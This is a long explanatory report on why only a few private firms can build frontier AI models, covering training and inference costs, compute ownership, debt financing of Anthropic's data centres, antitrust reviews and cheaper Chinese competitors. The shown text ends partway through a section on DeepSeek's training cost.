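# Power concentration in AI: why only a few private firms can build frontier systems and how that shapes who governs AI risk

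## Frontier AI, its few developers and three claims about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract, answer questions about chemistry and operate a web browser, whereas most earlier AI programs did one job each. A few private companies, known as frontier developers, train frontier models. These companies also make many of the decisions about the models that affect everyone else, such as how much testing is enough, which dangers are tolerable, and who gets access and when.

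People disagree about whether this arrangement is a problem and, if so, what kind. Some critics object to how much money a company needs to take part. Others object that the leading companies influence the laws that govern them, or that people who live with the results have no say. These objections are often raised together, but they rest on different facts, so one may be right even if another is wrong.

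### Building and running a frontier model

Today's frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Training is the search for weights that make the network's output useful. The developer first gathers and cleans a large amount of text, images and other data. During pre-training, a program feeds the data through the network, compares the network's prediction (for a language model, usually the next word) with the actual data, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

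Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of good answers, then rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. Post-training takes less computing than pre-training but much more human labour. A training run is the computation that produces the model, excluding earlier experiments and later use. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, but labels the estimate speculative.

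Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do tasks. A single answer takes little computing, but a widely used model answers questions continuously, and newer models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, which multiplies the computing per question. Even in 2022, before most of this growth, Google and Meta attributed 60–70% of the energy they used for AI to inference, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A developer therefore still needs chips after training ends, and needs more of them as use of its models grows.

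A frontier AI developer needs chips, electricity, data, researchers and capital. Most computing capacity, or "compute", comes from processors designed by one company, Nvidia. These chips use a lot of electricity, and data centres of all kinds used over a fifth of Ireland's supply in 2023. Training data comes partly from the open web and partly from private collections, which favours companies that already run large platforms. Researchers who can make a training run succeed are scarce and expensive. Capital pays for the other four, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

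Developers can also follow the leading firms at lower cost through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have obtained highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. They add that the method cannot directly push the frontier forward because it needs an existing teacher.

### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

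The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through Google DeepMind). Two other American developers, Meta (through Meta Superintelligence Labs) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, owned by the rocket company SpaceX), have the resources to compete with them. Epoch AI (2026) judged that these five had the most computing capacity of any AI developers in 2025–2026, but acknowledged that its researchers know the American industry best. The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are close behind in capability but have much less hardware.

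Most of the Chinese challengers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones depend on who measures and how. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The later figure comes from a general index of capability, on which the gap was about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Narrower tests from autumn 2026 show longer lags of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in hacking.

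These numbers come from different tests, so they aren't good evidence that the gap is widening. They may all understate how far behind the followers are, though. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret, probably because public questions leak into training data and inflate scores. The comparison also leaves out the leading companies' unreleased systems, which Bengio and colleagues note are more capable than the public ones. The followers are therefore some months behind the best released model and further behind the best model in existence.

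China's leading AI firms lag by a few months in quality but are much further behind in revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

### Markets, infrastructure and decisions

"Concentration" can mean at least three things here, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

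The *International AI Safety Report* defines market concentration as the degree to which a small number of companies control an industry, which reduces competition and gives those companies more control over prices and innovation. It attributes concentration in AI to high entry costs and self-reinforcing advantages. A large developer spreads the one-off cost of a model over more customers, and its users generate data that improves the next model. Small firms that do well tend to become acquisition targets.

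The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, describes the market for models as highly oligopolistic but also contested. The number of developers offering the best model available at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and such a position typically lasts only a few months. Prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, which would be unlikely if developers were colluding to keep them high. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, chiefly because of conditions in the markets that supply model developers.

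Ownership is even more concentrated upstream, in chips, data centres and power connections, and that concentration is increasing. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the owners of very large data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Some hyperscalers are also frontier developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

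The power to decide that a risk is acceptable and go ahead is also concentrated. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal duties. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

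Any of these can exist without the others. Dozens of competing developers might rent computing power from the same three cloud providers. A monopolist may have no power over risk, as when a public inspector sets and enforces a water company's purity standards. Eight developers in a price war may each remain the sole judge of their own model's safety, and lower prices do little for people who aren't customers. A developer that releases its model's weights openly gives up control over who uses the model and can't recall it if it proves dangerous.

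It is also unclear whether less concentration would mean less danger. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes a scenario in which a few firms with monopoly profits gather resources faster than many smaller rivals could, and so develop more powerful and riskier models sooner. On the other hand, competition discourages caution, because a company that delays a release for further tests loses customers to one that does not. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger is an empirical question.

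The 2026 edition of the safety report has no separate section on market concentration because its scope narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of capability. Bengio and colleagues still say that development costs are too high for independent scientists to repeat the work, and that developers hold information policymakers lack. They also discuss how healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, so that one fault can spread through many sectors at once.

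### How experts rate the centralisation of power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare concentration with other AI risks. It is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part between September and November 2025, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights.

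"Power centralisation" in this study covers the concentration of power and resources in groups that own or have access to powerful AI, and the resulting inequality. It ranked fourth for severity with a score of 3.47 out of 5, but the ranking means little because the top three risks all scored 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and 11% if they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts, whatever their field, named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second to the 26.8% who included weapons and cyberattacks.

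These figures measure opinion. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and they may well worry more than their colleagues do. Of the participants, 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The 18% is best read as a sign that informed people take the matter seriously, not as a frequency.

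The answers about who is exposed may be more useful. For nearly all the risks, the experts judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" most vulnerable. The second group means members of the public, consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions without necessarily using the systems. The experts considered infrastructure providers the least vulnerable. They assigned responsibility for dealing with the risks mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Aviation and medicine also have one group that bears a danger and another that must prevent it, but binding standards and liability connect the two. Saeri and colleagues argue that the equivalents for AI are new or missing, though this is their interpretation and the survey did not test it.

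### Three claims

The dispute over frontier developers comes down in large part to these propositions:

1. Cost and infrastructure keep all but a few private firms from building frontier models.
2. Talk of extreme risk strengthens incumbents, the firms that already hold a leading position.
3. Market-led risk management leaves affected groups without means of intervention.

Frontier training is undisputedly expensive. The cost claim is that this expense, along with the small number of people who own the machines, determines who can take part. The claim gains support if the list of frontier developers stays short as costs climb, if newcomers arrive only with a hyperscaler's money or data centres, and if public computers prove too small for a frontier training run. It fails if firms on a fraction of the leaders' budgets repeatedly match them, or if a university or a government does. Distillation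 complicates the test, because a company that catches up by training on a rival's outputs shows that following is cheap but leaves open how much a leader must spend. The size of the gap also matters, because a model four months behind may be good enough for most customers and still leave its maker with no say over what happens at the frontier.

The claim about risk talk concerns its effects, so it does not depend on whether the warnings are sincere or true. A company may believe a warning and still profit from it. The usual suspicion is that fear of catastrophe produces costly rules that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. This could end in regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Lobbying alone does not amount to capture; there must also be evidence that the rules, or the lack of them, favoured the industry at the public's expense.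 The OECD warns that dominant firms could shape regulation through undue influence, but this describes a possibility. Evidence for the claim would include rules that officials justify by extreme risk and that burden challengers more than leaders, or contracts and privileged access that leaders win because of their warnings. The claim would be weaker if the leaders fought the rules their warnings inspired, if those rules spared small developers, or if the warnings brought the companies lawsuits, delays and lost business.

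The remaining claim depends heavily on how its terms are defined. Risk management is market-led when companies, their boards, investors and customers decide how to handle risks and no public authority can bind them. An affected group consists of people who bear the effects of an AI system or its infrastructure but don't own it and may not buy anything from its owner. A means of intervention is a way to learn of a decision, contest it, stop it or obtain compensation for it, such as a permit hearing, a lawsuit, a regulator or a vote. Read literally, the claim is too strong, because ordinary law applies to AI companies and an injured person can sue. But a lawsuit may not succeed. Bengio and colleagues observe that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, that responsibility is spread among developers, application builders and users, and that much of the evidence is not public.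 The claim should therefore be tested by whether a group had a means it could use in practice, in time to change the outcome or make good the loss.

Cases where an affected group learned of a harm months late, or could only boycott a product it had never bought, support the claim. Evidence against it would include cases where a group stopped or changed a company's decision through a court, or through pressure from customers and investors. Public authorities also ignore people, so it matters whether affected groups do better where a regulator has binding powers. If they don't, leaving risk to the market is not the cause of the problem.

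## OpenAI and Anthropic: what it costs to stay at the frontier

The price quoted for a frontier model usually covers only its final training run, which OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI reconstructed that spending from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI's cloud costs that year included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only the part of a larger sum that OpenAI charged to 2024. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI was spreading that sum over two years, which would make it $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives about $5 billion of compute for research and development (R&D).

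OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. That was 9.6% of its R&D compute spending, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic data (training material that a model generates) and models that OpenAI never released. Much of this work tests new ideas. A developer tries an idea on a small model, then on a larger one to check whether the gain holds, and only then commits a large cluster to it for months.

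These numbers are rough. OpenAI's documents dated from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter, and outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates "training" from "research". The estimate for GPT-4.5 is especially uncertain. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion. But even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so it seems safe to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two Chinese developers with far smaller budgets. They also warn that shares of spending differ from shares of computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

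A newcomer with $500 million could therefore have rented the machines for OpenAI's final runs, but it would not have known which runs to make. Finding out cost OpenAI about nine times as much. A newcomer might not have to repeat that research, because ideas spread through publications and rumour, and it can train its model on the outputs of a rival's. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu checked two followers and found that only one fitted this prediction, so the evidence is inconclusive. The cost of leading is closer to the whole R&D budget than to the price of a single run, which is at best a guide to the cost of following.

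Developers also spend heavily on staff. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the full development costs of a few models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Anthropic's 2025 expenses were divided similarly. Epoch AI estimates them at $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

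### Pricing a single training run

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, but anyone who knows its size can estimate the price. Denain and Wu use this formula:

*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

The peak is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. A run achieves only a fraction of that peak, called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the division gives the number of chip-hours. Multiplying that number by the rental price gives the cost.

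xAI (now SpaceXAI) released Grok 4 in July 2025, after a training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip of the H100 generation has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation it performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, the run would have needed about 470 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $0.9 billion at $2 an hour. With 200,000 such chips, it would have taken a little over three months.

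Neither the 30% nor the $2 is a measurement of what happened at xAI. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15–35% in pre-training and prices of $1.50 to $3, and across those ranges the answer moves by a factor of almost five:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4bn | $1.9bn | $2.8bn |
| 30% | 468 million | $0.7bn | $0.9bn | $1.4bn |
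| 35% | 401 million | $0.6bn | $0.8bn | $1.2bn |

Utilisation this low is plausible. During reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards correct outputs, the model generates long answers, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20% for this stage. If half of Grok 4's operations ran at 30% and the other half at 10%, the average would be 15% and the cost $1.9 billion. Lower-precision arithmetic would reduce the estimate. For models trained with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu raise the peak to 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would cut the $0.9 billion to about $0.6 billion.

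The formula also assumes that the developer rents its hardware, at a price that includes the provider's profit, but xAI had its own data centres. When Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of frontier models both ways, the estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on hardware depreciation and energy. The run may therefore have cost xAI closer to half a billion dollars, though it had to pay for the data centres first.

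Grok 4's training run is still the largest on Epoch AI's public record. This probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in growth, because the leading developers have disclosed little about the size of their models since early 2025. Training compute at the frontier had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would cost $4.7 billion on the same assumptions, and somewhat less on newer chips. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

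Final runs do not always grow, however, and their cost can fall even as the cost of staying at the frontier rises. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI. With the speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, the formula gives a cost of only about $120 million at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour. Yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

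### Chips, buildings and borrowed money

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, then $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The industry measures data centres by electrical power, and one gigawatt would supply roughly 800,000 American homes.

To make the two figures comparable, Epoch AI converts the capital into an annual charge that repays it with interest over the life of the equipment. The charge is 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings, which last longer. The total is $8.5 billion a year, 60% of it for servers. Electricity is only about $0.6 billion on the same assumptions. The total depends far more on how long the chips last. It is about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

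This is a model of a hypothetical American site that uses one type of Nvidia server and takes all its power from the grid. A separate estimate by Epoch AI is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads.

Very few companies could pay such sums out of their own earnings. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American infrastructure, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project.

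The larger part pays for chips. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who have a claim on the chips if the rent stops. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lending, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders provide the money in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the collateral.

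The debt has three layers, or tranches, with different terms:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

Broadcom, the chip company that supplies the TPU systems, has promised to step in if Anthropic defaults, though it lends no money itself. It could then take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it would cover the A1 and A2 lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders in the B tranche would get only what remained. They charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, a difference that would come to $660 million a year on the $24 billion A2 tranche. Broadcom's promise could be saving Anthropic at most that much on the tranche, because the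 A2 lenders' lower rate also reflects their earlier repayment.

The smaller part of the debt, about $15.2 billion, pays for data centres at five sites with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. At each site, a developer contributes the land, permits and power connection, and a project company borrows the money to build. The cloud firm Fluidstack rents the finished building, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. Google is the guarantor in this arrangement.

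The developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% for Lake Mariner. If Fluidstack misses rent there, Google can either pay it and take over the lease or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for this guarantee, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. TeraWulf still has to finish the buildings, and Google's support for each lease begins only when that lease does.

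Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. Anthropic's financing supports this, since investors lent against years of future rent from a company with a short record, but it is much weaker evidence about anyone else. Broadcom's guarantee covers 87% of the chip debt. Broadcom and Google gave guarantees because they profit when more TPUs go into service, so they have a reason to back a customer that can fill a data centre but little reason to back a university or a start-up with an untested model.

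Some investors did take a direct risk on Anthropic and its chips with the unguaranteed $4.5 billion, but they charged 8.5%, and Anthropic was already among the leaders. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the first of a series that will support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic has since found other sources of money. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before the sale.

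In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost far more than capacity booked years ahead, and had taken a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations.

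Anthropic is trying to avoid that premium by signing long contracts. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, now total about $895.4 billion and run for up to two decades. Some of the capacity it has arranged is less certain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals or include a right to terminate.

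### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five hyperscalers' 71% share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 had grown from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data do not capture every owner. Google alone owned about a quarter. Use is spread differently. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference together:

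| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is among the most certain because the company has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew even faster, about seventeenfold over those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is unclear how their parent companies divide chips between frontier models, cloud customers and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show. The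 order of the top two could easily be wrong.

The totals also depend on whether they include the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether these chips count as the developer's. The developer earns revenue from them but may be unable to switch them to research. Including them might add about a quarter to either company's total.

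The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five developers' combined share at probably less than half. This weakens the strongest version of the cost claim. Enough chips exist to supply many more frontier training runs, but most are used for other things, and a newcomer lacks the money to outbid the current users.

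The money OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute may soon buy less of it. Together they probably had 15–20% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, and both were adding to it faster than the industry was. If the two started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, because sustaining that growth would take far more investment than the industry can easily find. But a chip-hour already cost about 30% more in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by these two companies are the most likely reason. An increase of that size adds about $280 million to the cost of a training run as large as Grok 4's.

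Competition for computing capacity has led Anthropic and Google to rent from a rival, SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. In May 2026 Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Techopedia that the price was nearly $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX had signed further deals by October, and that the total could reach $120.5 billion through 2029. Once all the capacity is delivered, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month. However, according to Cape Fear Advisors, either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice from early 2027, before much of the capacity meant to replace it arrives.

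xAI is therefore an odd witness on barriers to entry. It was a newcomer that quickly built some of the world's largest data centres and trained the largest model on public record, which shows that entry was possible for a founder as rich as Elon Musk. Yet within a year of Grok 4's release its parent company was renting out a large part of that capacity to a competitor with more customers.

### Fixed costs and the loop from revenue to compute

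In *Neural Network Effects*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Jai Vipra try to explain why such an industry might become concentrated. They first argue that training is a fixed cost, which a large developer spreads over more customers, while each extra answer costs comparatively little. One model can also serve programmers, copy-editors and hospitals, so the developer doesn't pay for training again in each new market (an economy of scope).

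In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and had about $4.5 billion in revenue, so it spent about 91 cents on that compute for every dollar of revenue. A rival with the same research programme and a tenth of the revenue would have spent about nine dollars for every dollar of revenue.

Answering questions, known as inference, is no longer cheap, and this matters more than it did when Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024. Inference cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and used about half of OpenAI's compute that year. Those costs rise with sales, so a large developer has a smaller advantage than a company selling copies of office software. But the fixed cost recurs, because a model holds its lead for a few months and then the developer has to pay for the next one.

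Feedback loops make the advantage of size harder to overcome. Korinek and Vipra point to the data that users generate and to customers who stay because switching is a nuisance. The strongest loop at present seems to be financial. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. In April it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave, another cloud provider. The Colossus rental followed. The extra chips let Anthropic serve more customers and run more experiments, which should bring in more revenue.

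In a more speculative loop in their analysis, the leading developer uses its own AI to build the next generation and pulls away from everyone else. Anthropic now sees something like the first half of this loop as a near prospect. According to Rijo, the company wrote in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This would not necessarily concentrate the industry. The gap between developers could stay where it is if several reach that point together, or if their discoveries spread as quickly as earlier ones did.

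The evidence that the market for models is tipping, or sliding towards one or two firms, is mixed so far. Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies that had overtaken the original GPT-4 by October 2024, and competition had pushed prices close to the cost of running the models. Some of that pressure remains. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second, and Nolan notes that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off the increase. Companies still compete in this market, but they need to spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute to do so, and price competition makes that spending harder to recover for those with fewer customers.

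### Partners who are also rivals

Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which one company or a close alliance controls several stages of production. A cloud provider with a stake in one developer could withhold chips from that developer's rivals, or use its power in cloud computing to gain power in the market for models. *AI monopolies*, a summary of their earlier study for the journal *Economic Policy*, recommends close antitrust scrutiny of such ties. It adds that if AI comes to resemble an essential service such as electricity, the law should stop monopoly providers from deciding arbitrarily who gets access.

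In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained equity, revenue-sharing rights, and some consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could limit other developers' access to chips and engineers, make it costly to change provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

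Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had the narrower task of deciding whether the same partnerships counted as mergers it could review. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not. In March 2025 it reached the same decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The authority stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

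The cloud companies have the hardware, but they mostly lack control, which is what regulators look for under merger law. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the business elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

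Anthropic told investors much the same thing as the American officials had. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warned, in a passage quoted by Forlini, that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn enough about its business to "inform their competitive strategies".

Anthropic reduces the danger by spreading its work across several clouds and at least four kinds of chip, and it has spent years on software that moves jobs between them. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft, now also buys from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Suppliers who compete for such large customers cannot dictate terms as a monopolist could. Anthropic is also setting up its own dedicated capacity, called Anthropic Direct, with lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years. But it may finance its infrastructure through existing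 partners, with up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Even with more cash than almost any other business, Anthropic still needs its competitors' help to become less dependent on them.

### If the boom ends

All these contracts rest on the assumption that demand will keep growing. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its commitments. Its customers have made no matching commitment, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave whenever they like. A bust might seem likely to reduce concentration, since the companies that have spent the most have the most to lose.

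Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their failing rivals in a bust unless regulators act first. He compares AI with the railways. The American railway boom ended in waves of bankruptcy, but the track was still useful. After the panic of 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan, who still had money, combined the bankrupt lines into a handful of large systems.

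Anthropic's financing shows how this could happen in AI. Broadcom could take over the lease on Anthropic's TPUs if Anthropic stopped paying for them, and Google, which trains its own frontier models, could take over the Lake Mariner building if Fluidstack stopped paying rent. These clauses are fairly ordinary and exist to reassure lenders, but they also settle in advance who would get the first chance to take over the building and much of the equipment.

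Wheeler's prediction depends on the strongest firms staying financially strong. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, so they too would enter a slump with less cash to spare than before. A slump would also make chips cheaper. Every 50 cents off the price of a chip-hour cuts the cost of a training run the size of Grok 4's by about $234 million, so a newcomer with cash could train a model for less than at any time since the boom began. It would still have to pay for the experiments and find lenders when many had just lost money on AI.

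## DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot: competing on smaller budgets

Four Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier on budgets far below those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their progress is the strongest evidence against the claim that cost keeps others out. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University. MiniMax makes video generators as well as language models, and Moonshot makes the Kimi models. All four publish the weights of their main language models.

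Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with far less computing than OpenAI used for GPT-5 or xAI for Grok 4, both released the previous summer. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, GPT-5 about 11 times as much and Grok 4 about 86 times as much. Yet the three models scored similarly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability: 148.2 for Kimi K2.5, 150.0 for GPT-5 and 147.4 for Grok 4, with margins of error of several points. At 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the final training run would have cost about $11 million for Kimi K2.5 and $900 million for Grok 4. The FLOP figures for the two American models are speculative, but only very large errors could account for the gap in computing.

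### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure of this kind dates from December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported a training cost of $5.576 million in the technical report. DeepSeek calculated this by assuming a rent of $2 for each of 2.788 million chip-hours. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000.

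The number is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), because it is a "mixture of experts", in which a routing component selects a few parts of the network for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the rental formula, that much computation costs about $6 million.

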